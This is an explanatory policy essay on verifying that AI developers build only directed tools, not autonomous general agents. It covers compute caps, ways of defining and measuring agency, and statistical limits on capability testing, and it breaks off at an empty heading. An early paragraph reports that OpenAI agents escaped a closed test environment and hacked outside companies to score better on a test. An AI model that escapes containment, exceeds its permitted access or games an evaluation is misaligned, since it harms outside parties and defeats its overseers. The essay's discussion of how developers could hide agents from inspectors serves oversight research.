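# Verifying that AI developers build only tools and not autonomous general agents

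## What would a tool-only rule ask of developers?

A tool-only rule is a law or international agreement that lets developers build AI tools but forbids them to build autonomous general agents. Tool AI here means AI that people direct and oversee, and that does not combine high capability, generality and autonomy. An autonomous general agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps and across many domains with little human direction. The rule would permit a program that predicts how proteins fold, or a chatbot that answers questions and leaves any action to its user, but not a system that could run a company unattended.

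Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, makes the fullest case for such a rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre argues that people could not control machines that outthink them and act on their own, and that competition between companies and states is pushing developers to build such machines. Aguirre also argues that tools would deliver most of what people want from AI, especially in medicine and science, but grants that some cures would arrive later and considers that a real drawback.

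Calls for a means of restraint increased in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), counted 1,224 employee signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on the test.

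The signatories said that the means to put rules like a tool-only rule into practice are missing. Such means are needed because no company or country will hold back alone while its rivals press on. The signatories did not propose a tool-only rule themselves or ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the text was too soft. He doubts that security measures and oversight would help once AI systems start to improve themselves.

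### Two proposals and what they measure

Aguirre's target is systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system that lacks any one of these is easier to manage. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only within one narrow job. A personal assistant may be both general and autonomous so long as it is weak. Some agents therefore count as tools, and Aguirre's list of tool AI includes advanced coding assistants and "competent but narrow and controllable agents".

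The proposal has four parts. First, developers would report how much computation they use once it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP for training a model or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for running one. FLOP are the individual additions and multiplications that make up AI computation. Second, hard caps would be set a hundred times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running. Third, anyone who built a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm it does whether or not a court finds fault. They would be exempt if an approved safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) showed the system to be weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Fourth, there would be a tiered system of licences.

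| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, with a kill switch that nobody can remove |
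| Above either computing cap | Ban until states agree to lift the cap | Ban until states agree to lift the cap |

The ladder is more permissive at the top than the essay's rhetoric suggests. A system with all three properties needs permission, and only exceeding a computing threshold triggers an outright ban. Aguirre's campaign site, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, would permit such systems only once there is a guarantee that they are secure. For now that is close to a prohibition, but the decision depends on a regulator's judgement of a safety case.

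In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its operative articles set limits based on the amount of computation used in training. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to review, use only approved techniques, and wait for written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

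Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s take roughly a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could not easily reach the forbidden range.

A cap on computing becomes less effective as methods improve. In the conference version of the paper (2026), the MIRI group cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored facilities. It does not restrict work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or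 self-driving cars.

Both proposals limit computing as a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit a trained model's abilities directly, but fall back on computing because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Aguirre calls computing a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and doubts that a cap would prevent dangerous general AI unless it were quite low. Computing is practical to limit because the chips are scarce and expensive, a handful of companies make them, and operations can be counted. Under the MIRI draft, verifiers also need not investigate motive, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence.

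The limits that inspectors can measure do not fully match the rule's purpose. A very large model that only answers questions would breach Aguirre's cap, while a smaller or older model could run as an agent without breaching it. The MIRI draft leaves the second possibility open because it defines a "training run" as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, and giving an existing model the means to act adjusts none. The draft allows this partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement soon became dated. Axios reports that by June 2026 Anthropic was saying that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code.

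### From training run to working agent

Developers can turn an existing model into an agent by changing how they use it. They can have a coding model suggest the next line as a programmer types, or leave the same model alone to complete a whole project, such as adding a payments page to a web shop.

Both begin as a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers called weights ("parameters" in the MIRI draft). In pre-training, the main stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and code. The network predicts the next fragment, a scoring rule compares the prediction with what came next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right fragment more probable. Some coding models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, also train on files with a piece cut out of the middle, so that they can suggest a line when the cursor is partway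 through a file. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also describes software that the developers supply to convert the model's output into the format that autocomplete programs expect.

Post-training is all the training that comes after that. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on examples of instructions carried out correctly. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A recorded attempt is called a rollout. For the line suggestion, a rollout may be a single completion, scored by whether the code then works. For the project, it is a long transcript of the files the model opened, its edits, the tests it ran and the errors it read, and the score may come only at the end.

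The weights stay fixed after training. Running the model to generate output is called inference, and by itself inference produces text. The suggested line appears on the screen, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing.

To complete the project, the model needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of permitted commands. The model outputs a command, such as opening a file. The scaffold executes it, adds the result to a running record, and sends the whole record back to the model for the next command. The loop continues until the model outputs that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost. The programmer may be present only at the start and the end.

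Training a coding tool can be very similar to training a coding agent. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) trained open Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion weights to restore missing pieces of code, then applied existing agent post-training and ran the models in the scaffolds SWE-agent and OpenHands. The main tests were two sets of software-repair tasks, one of 500 and one of 300, that a model works through in a loop. The models also took ordinary coding tests, with no agent loop, to check that they had kept their earlier skill. Restoring missing code is an exercise that suits autocomplete, and its use here to prepare models for agent work is one sign of how far the training of tools and agents has merged.

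Another reason that capability increases autonomy is that errors compound over a project's steps. If a project takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently and with no chance to correct a mistake, it finishes with probability *pⁿ*. Aguirre gives the example of 20 steps at 97 per cent reliability, where the model finishes the project about half the time. At 99.5 per cent, it finishes about nine times in ten. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so this is a rough estimate, but a developer who only wanted to make line suggestions more dependable would also make the model better at working in the agent loop.

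Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to make an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. As possible solutions, Aguirre suggests that developers could train "myopic" models with a limited ability to plan, or build pure "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

### Four tasks for the verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules, which is separate from punishing those who do not. The verifier may be a regulator, an international body or a rival state. Developers first declare their large computing clusters and what they did with them, down to the model's weights, the training code, and the data used to train and run the model. Because these details are among a company's most valuable secrets, the paper proposes that the verifier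 examine them through secured hardware that reveals very little, perhaps only a pass or a fail.

Suppose that the maker of the coding assistant declares one training run and one service that suggests lines. The verifier then has four things to do:

1. Check that the declared uses are accurate, so that the declared run really produced this model and the service really runs it.
2. Check that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. Here that means checking that the assistant is a tool.
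3. Check that known data centres hold no undeclared work, such as another training run in which the model practises whole projects.
4. Check that no hidden data centres exist where that run could take place instead.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the chances for the four separate checks. As a hypothetical example, if a verifier had a 90% chance of exposing a false declaration, 90% for undeclared work, 80% for a hidden data centre, and only 20% for a disguised agent, the overall chance would be about 20%. This is only a rule of thumb, because a developer might spread small violations across several checks, or find that the violation least likely to be caught costs too much.

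A tool-only rule depends unusually heavily on the check of properties. Under a cap on computing, the verifier totals the operations in the declared run and compares the sum with the limit. If the rule forbids certain training data, the verifier can search the data. A tool-only rule requires the verifier to establish that an ability is absent, and Aguirre's wording makes the standard stricter. The proposal's liability rules define a passive system as one with very little ability "even under modest modification" to act or to perform complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement, and a scaffold is arguably a modest modification. Even if the maker of the coding assistant declared every run truthfully and accounted for every chip, the verifier would not know whether the model was a tool.

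Baker and colleagues leave the writing of technical rules and the accompanying tests as an open problem outside their study. They also consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, though they acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous even when deployed on a smaller scale. One copy of the coding model working on one project uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. Before an inspector could test it, someone would have to define agency as something a model can be clearly tested for.

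## Can agency be defined so that an inspector can test for it?

Researchers have not settled what an AI agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, date the confusion to the 1970s and find that even the leading companies differ. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user. Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A coding assistant that finishes whole projects by following a fixed sequence of steps would be an agent under OpenAI's definition but arguably not under Anthropic's. An inspector would need a more exact definition to classify that assistant.

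Most formal attempts to define agency start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or we can treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. Dennett called the second approach the intentional stance and thought it justified wherever it helps with prediction. It helps a great deal with a chess program but not with a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola.

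### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe by a rule linking inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that we describe by the goal it acts to achieve. Any system can be described either way, so the observer works out how probable the observed actions are under each description, and Bayes' rule converts the result into a probability that the system is an agent:

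*P*(agent | actions) = *P*(actions | agent) × *P*(agent) ÷ [*P*(actions | agent) × *P*(agent) + *P*(actions | device) × *P*(device)]

*P*(agent) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned before watching. Orseau and colleagues set it at one half. *P*(actions | agent) is an average over a list of candidate goals, weighted by how likely the observer thought each goal was.

Suppose an inspector watches a coding assistant working alone on a web shop's code, where it can issue one of four commands at each step. Each observed command has a probability of 0.5 if the assistant is a device whose next command is determined by the latest error message, and 0.9 if it is an agent with the goal "make the tests pass". The probability of five such commands is therefore 0.5⁵ = 0.031 for a device and 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for an agent. If the inspector considered both equally likely beforehand, the probability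 that the assistant is an agent is now 0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.031), or 95 per cent.

Other inspectors could watch the same commands and disagree. In the table below, a candidate goal that does not fit predicts each command with probability 0.25, the same as chance.

| Inspector's assumptions | Probability of "agent" after 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Even prior, one candidate goal, which fits | 95% | 99.7% |
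| Prior of 1 in 100, one candidate goal, which fits | 16% | 78% |
| Even prior, 20 candidate goals, one of which fits | 49% | 95% |
| Even prior, no candidate goal fits | 3% | 0.1% |

Observing a system for longer corrects for a sceptical prior or a long list of candidate goals. But if the true goal is missing from the list, longer observation makes the inspector more confident in the wrong answer. This is a problem for verification, because the inspector may be looking for a goal that nobody has declared.

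Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a simulated grid, with four coloured balloons as the candidate goals. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and whatever lay directly in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 900 times more probable for an agent than for a device. If the prior probability of an agent had been one in a thousand instead of one half, the two explanations would have been almost equally likely after that evidence. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was much more probable.

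In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the agent could have only one goal, the device description fitted this path about a trillion times better than the agent description. Once the researchers allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent description fitted the same path better, by an even larger factor.

An inspector who finds that a system is an agent also learns little about how dangerous it is. Orseau and colleagues consider the AlphaGo network that proposes moves, used without any search through future positions. It only reacts to the board, yet it is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a list of its weights is enormous. A tool-only rule would permit a system this narrow. The calculation addresses autonomy at most, so the inspector would have to establish generality and capability separately.

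### How much does a goal help to predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the comparison between agent and device with a comparison between purpose and chance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), records how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice. In slightly simplified notation:

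MEG(*π*, *U*) = max over *π′* in Π(*U*) of *E* [ Σ ( log *π′*(*D* | *Pa*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

- *π* is the system's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation.
- *U* is the candidate goal, written as a score for every outcome.
- *D* is a decision, *Pa* is the information available when the system makes it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum Σ runs over all the decisions.
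- Π(*U*) is a set of model policies. For each average score that a system could reach on *U*, it contains the policy that reaches that score and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) The set therefore covers clumsy pursuit of the goal as well as perfect pursuit.
- *E* is the average over what the system does when it follows *π*.

In a simple example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a coin toss, the figure is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at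 random scores zero. Under the formula, a mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's position.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) needs no prior, and it is zero for any outcome the system cannot influence. If the inspector does not know the goal, an algorithm can search a class of goals and return the highest score it finds. But scores add up over decisions. A hundred two-way choices have a maximum score of about 69, so a legal threshold would be meaningless unless the law also specified the task.

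The choice of what to measure matters more. Any fully predictable system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. The score may also be misleadingly low if the inspector does not think to measure the outcome the system pursues. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence "does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness", yet the maker of a supposed tool would have to show that it lacks goal-directedness. The inspector must also be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be infeasible for anything much larger than the small grid worlds of the experiments.

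A thermostat would score high on this measure, because the goal of a steady temperature predicts almost perfectly when it switches on and off. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) suggests an experiment that distinguishes it from a more capable agent. If the thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill the room, because it keeps the air conditioner running as the temperature drops. A system that kept the room warm after many such changes would need to track the effects of its actions. An inspector could similarly change the coding assistant's tools partway through a project and check whether the assistant still finishes the project.

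Even then, as Levine points out, an observer needs further assumptions to infer both a system's aims and its beliefs about the world from its behaviour. If the assistant deletes the shop's customer records, it may have aimed to delete them, or it may have aimed to free disk space and mistaken the records for a spare copy.

### Does a rule need an objective measure?

Because of difficulties like these, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, and another observer may reasonably use a different model.

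An observer who tries to infer a goal from behavior must decide how finely to specify it. A tennis player who wins quickly may have wanted to win, or to win within an hour, and the match fits both. The surroundings can also make determined pursuit look the same as random movement. If a black hole replaced the cheese a mouse was seeking, the mouse would end up inside it whichever way it turned. Other agents make behavior even harder to interpret. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the observer must work out what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

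Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would settle the question, because different networks can achieve the same thing in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance.

That experiment is weaker evidence than the conceptual arguments, because the small networks sorted data points and did not act on anything, and the program was given only their raw weights. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked instead at activations, the temporary values that a network computes as it runs. They instructed GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to find its way to a target square on a grid. From its activations they recovered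 a rough map of the model's position and the target's, as well as plans for several moves ahead.

So some information about goals can be read. But Arghal and colleagues knew the goal because they had set it, and an inspector trying to find an undeclared one would not know what to look for. Their behavioural tests also show how easily an observer could infer the wrong goal. When they left a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and someone who did not know the task might have concluded that its goal was to collect keys.

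These problems don't rule out a law, because a law can use a measure that people have merely agreed on. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In the IBM Research paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) calls such thresholds arbitrary and without scientific grounding. But two inspectors who add up the same operations will get the same total, and the developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold.

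Parties to an agreement could do something similar for agency by fixing the test environments, the outcomes to record, the candidate goals and the passing score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a similar answer to the objection that goals are a matter of interpretation, arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and ties it to stated candidate goals. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a measure that is also set by convention. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system on five observable dimensions and converts the scores into levels, so that regulators can match the amount of oversight to the level. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

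*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the related objection that inferring agency from outward behaviour is circular, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency. It also warns against confusing imitation with real agency. That distinction is important for deciding whether a machine bears moral responsibility, but much less so for a tool-only rule, whose supporters would be just as worried by a program that merely imitated an agent well enough to run a company. The paper proposes a measurable condition that every agent must meet. This would still be valuable to a verifier, but only if useful tools fail the condition, since failing it would be direct evidence that a system is not an agent.

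Agreement stops inspectors from reaching different verdicts, but they can still miss a goal that is not on the agreed list of candidates. Publishing the list may make this more likely, since developers would know which goals inspectors will not look for. Rival states would also have to negotiate the list, and each would have a reason to prefer one that its own systems would pass. An inspector could certify at most that no goal on the list predicted the system's behaviour beyond the agreed score in the agreed environments.

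### Capability, training or use

Legislators can also avoid the question of goals altogether. A law could depend on what a system is able to do, on how its developer trained it, or on how people use it. (The treaty that bans biological weapons takes yet another approach and defines what it forbids by purpose.)

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 contains a capability test. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the forbidden system partly as one that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities or better across a broad range of domains. The bill faces long odds in Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An earlier Senate bill addresses autonomy more directly. It would require a federal programme to assess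 systems that can operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*.

The words about easy modification prevent a developer from escaping the ban by leaving off the scaffold, but they also require the inspector to judge systems that do not exist yet, and a capability test shows only the abilities that testers manage to bring out. The Sanders–Casar definition would forbid a harmless model that matches human experts in most fields but only answers questions, much like Aguirre's "oracles". It could miss a group of agents that together run a criminal business unattended, if each agent is below human level in most fields. The bill has a further clause on systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but such a group could do a great deal of damage without being capable of that.

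A test based on how a system was trained is attractive because inspectors could apply it before anyone runs the finished system. Osogami cites a proposal by Cohen and colleagues to prohibit agents that plan over long periods if their developers used enough resources in training to make dangerous abilities possible. A blunter version would forbid reinforcement learning on long tasks. That would ban a harmless Go program that learns by playing long games, but permit a language model trained only to predict text, even if the developer then attached it to a separate program that searches through possible plans and uses the model to carry out each part. Osogami describes such designs, in which the planning takes place outside the model and mostly after training.

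Reinforcement learning scores a system against an objective, but Levine notes that the resulting agent often does not adopt that objective, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. An inspector can therefore learn from training records what the developer encouraged, which is useful evidence of intent but weaker evidence of how the system will behave.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to infer how a model had been trained by examining the finished model. They fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 on mathematics problems, giving some versions feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others feedback on only one or ten tokens in each text. They treat sparse feedback as a rough stand-in for training that makes a system pursue distant rewards. A classifier that read the models' activations could tell the versions apart,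 with an accuracy above 70 per cent for those with dense feedback. That accuracy is too low to prove a developer's declaration false, and sparse feedback is itself weak evidence of agency.

Osogami's own proposal would test how a system is used, by limiting how many actions it may take in a row before a person has to step in. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, then sequences of *T* actions are acceptable, and once those have a good record the limit can rise again. Developers would submit a list of the actions their agent may take, the limit they propose, an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. Actions that could be catastrophic on their own, such as launching a nuclear weapon, could not be included in the list.

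This definition comes closest to what a tool-only rule is about, because the number of steps between human decisions is a fair description of how far people direct a system. The inspector also doesn't have to find a goal. However, the evidence would be weaker than the induction suggests. With only four possible commands, there are more than a million different sequences of ten, so nobody can try them all, and inspectors would have to judge whether a system is safe from the sequences tested so far.

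Counting actions is also hard. Osogami would let developers leave out steps with negligible outside effects, such as generating a single token. But one permitted action might be to run a script containing thousands of operations, and whether that counts as one action or thousands depends on a definition that the developer writes and the regulator has to approve.

A uniform limit would catch a greenhouse controller that opens vents and turns on taps thousands of times a month without asking anyone. Osogami would avoid this by setting a separate limit for each type of agent, which would require a regulator to make judgements about types. The limit could miss a group of agents that each stop on time but build on one another's results. Osogami would count the agents' actions jointly if they knowingly work together, but admits having no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

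Combining the tests would help only partly. If a system were illegal for failing any one of them, the law would miss fewer dangerous agents, but it would forbid the question-answering model, the Go program and the greenhouse controller. If a system were illegal only if it failed all three, those tools would be legal, but so would the language model with a separate planner, however long it ran unattended. Aguirre's tiered licences avoid some of these errors by attaching different duties to different combinations of properties, but a regulator still has to decide which properties a system has. A system's autonomy can also change after the inspection, because raising the limit on consecutive actions takes an edit to the scaffold and no new training.

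## Why is agency harder to verify than computing use?

An inspector checking a tool-only rule has to show that an ability is absent, while one checking a cap on computing only has to measure how much computing was used. That measurement is also difficult, but the inspector can work out how large the error might be.

### Counting operations

The number of operations in a training run is the product of four numbers:

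operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the maker of the coding assistant declares a training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days, at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

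10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is about thirty times the MIRI draft's cap and 3 per cent of Aguirre's.

The inspector can check that total against other evidence. Someone can count the chips, and the manufacturer has sales records. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use at most about 15 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, not including cooling. A meter reading of twice that would suggest undeclared chips. The inspector can also compare the total with the size of the model and its training data. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, so 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fit a model with 400 billion weights trained on 13 trillion tokens. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, these chips could not have performed more than 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in the 90 days.

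Baker and colleagues would track chips rather than the other ingredients of AI because chips are specialised and bulky. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, while electricity and engineers have many other uses. But many properties of AI models are difficult to verify directly, even for their developers, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

Utilisation is the least certain figure in the calculation. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, and it cannot easily be deduced from outside the chip. One of their solutions is to count chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. The inspector divides the declared operations by the most that a chip could realistically do in an hour, which gives the chip-hours the work needed,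 and treats any others as unexplained.

The 10,000 chips were on for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. If the inspector assumes 50 per cent utilisation, which training runs commonly achieve, the declared run accounts for only 17.3 million of them. The other 4.3 million would be enough for almost 8 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times the MIRI cap. The developer may have used them for a hidden second run, or its engineers may have achieved only 40 per cent utilisation on the declared one. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest developers reach the assumed utilisation, to avoid false alarms. The gap is uncomfortably large, but both sides know its size and can work to reduce it.

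### What 300 failures prove

Agency cannot be calculated the way computing use can, because it has no components to multiply and there is no physical limit on how much of it a given number of chips can produce. The inspector can give the model whole projects and count how many it finishes. One success shows that the model has the ability, but failures are harder to interpret.

Suppose the model fails all of *n* projects. If its chance of success on each is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

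(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After 300 failures and no successes, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate on such projects is below about 1 per cent. The approximation is good even for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the exact formula to false alarms in a different kind of AI test and gets upper bounds of 13.9 per cent for 0 events in 20 and 5.4 per cent for 0 in 54. The shortcut, dividing 3 by the sample size, gives 15 and 5.6 per cent.

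A rate of 1 per cent may still be too high. If customers started a million projects a year, the model could complete 10,000 of them unaided without contradicting the test. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the inspector would need three million failures, and a single project may take hours. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that if the true rate is low enough, no feasible number of trials makes a result of zero informative. A stricter scoring rule that also counts projects the model nearly finished can help, because these outcomes are more common and a test of practical size is more likely to detect one.

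The trials must also be independent, and often they are not. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results of zero or near zero that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. An inspector cannot simply use the number of such attempts as *n* in the formula. If 300 recorded failures came from 30 attempts at each of 10 projects, they might count as only 10 trials as evidence about a new project, and the upper bound would be 26 per cent.

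Even a perfect sample supports conclusions only about tasks and methods like those in the test. Three hundred failures to build a web shop do not show that the model would fail to run a laboratory, and failures with one scaffold do not rule out success with another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical bounds on an agent's chance of completing a multi-step task and warns that the bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test. Results also depend on elicitation, which is how hard testers try to bring out what the model can do. Undeclared computing still occupies chips and uses power, whereas an ability that the inspector did not test for leaves no such trace.

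### Four obstacles to measuring agency

Agency is harder to verify than computing use because it has no agreed unit of measurement and comes in degrees. A developer can also add it to a system after the inspection, and the same hardware and staff can do both permitted and forbidden work.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one more unit always means the same increase. Agency has the same problem. One assistant may work for 200 steps on a familiar kind of web shop, and another for 20 steps on a kind it has never encountered. Nobody can say which has more agency, or by how much, without first choosing how to weigh persistence against adaptability.

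Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that regulators could measure agency on a numerical scale. They object that existing tests of agents mostly record whether a task was completed, which mixes agency with intelligence. They would instead measure how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first approach fails. Small programs called probes would score each property from −1 to 1 using the model's internal activations, and regulators could then set ceilings as they do for emissions. One advantage of this method is that a model's activations may be harder to disguise than its answers.

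However, the proposal is untested, and Boddy and Joseph do not claim that three dimensions are enough. They also calibrate their unit to the spread of readings on a chosen set of test scenarios, so the same model could get a different score if they chose a different set. A regulator would still have to decide how to compare a persistent system that asks permission for everything with an independent one that gives up easily.

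Agency and computing use both come in degrees, but the parties can calculate a safe margin only for computing use. Any cap on computing is somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector can say that a run used 60 per cent of the allowance, and the parties can set the cap low enough to allow for measurement errors. A coding assistant, by contrast, may progress from completing a line to writing a function, then to running the tests and fixing what fails, and eventually to delivering the project. Each stage looks like an ordinary product improvement. Developers would have a commercial reason to stop just short of the legal limit, so inspectors would face many borderline systems.

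A model's training total grows only when the developer trains it further, which occupies chips that an inspector can count. Agency can increase without any such sign. A new scaffold requires no training, and where more training is necessary, the amount may be too small to notice among the chip-hours that the inspector already cannot explain. An inspector who approves a coding assistant therefore cannot be sure that it will still be only a tool a few days later, and has to consider the breakout time, meaning how quickly the developer could turn a permitted tool into a forbidden agent.

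Finally, a data centre that trains a chatbot can also train an agent, and engineers who build a permitted coding tool have most of the skills needed to build a forbidden agent. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to slow down by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable, and to publish regular breakdowns of how they use their chips. Companies can log and total the chip-hours, but someone then has to sort them into "capabilities" work and everything else. Although this distinction is simpler than the one between tools and agents, Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they cannot define the boundary crisply and that there are many edge cases.

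One estimate is that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. On the 10,000-chip cluster, 6 per cent of a 90-day run is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or twice the MIRI cap. A tool-only rule would also require inspectors to sort computing use into finer categories. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, "internal inference" includes safety evaluations, coding agents that help the company's staff, and rollouts for reinforcement learning. A model may work through the same software project in all three. These uses differ in what the company does with the result, which an inspector cannot learn from the number of chip-hours.

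### Computing totals can mislead too

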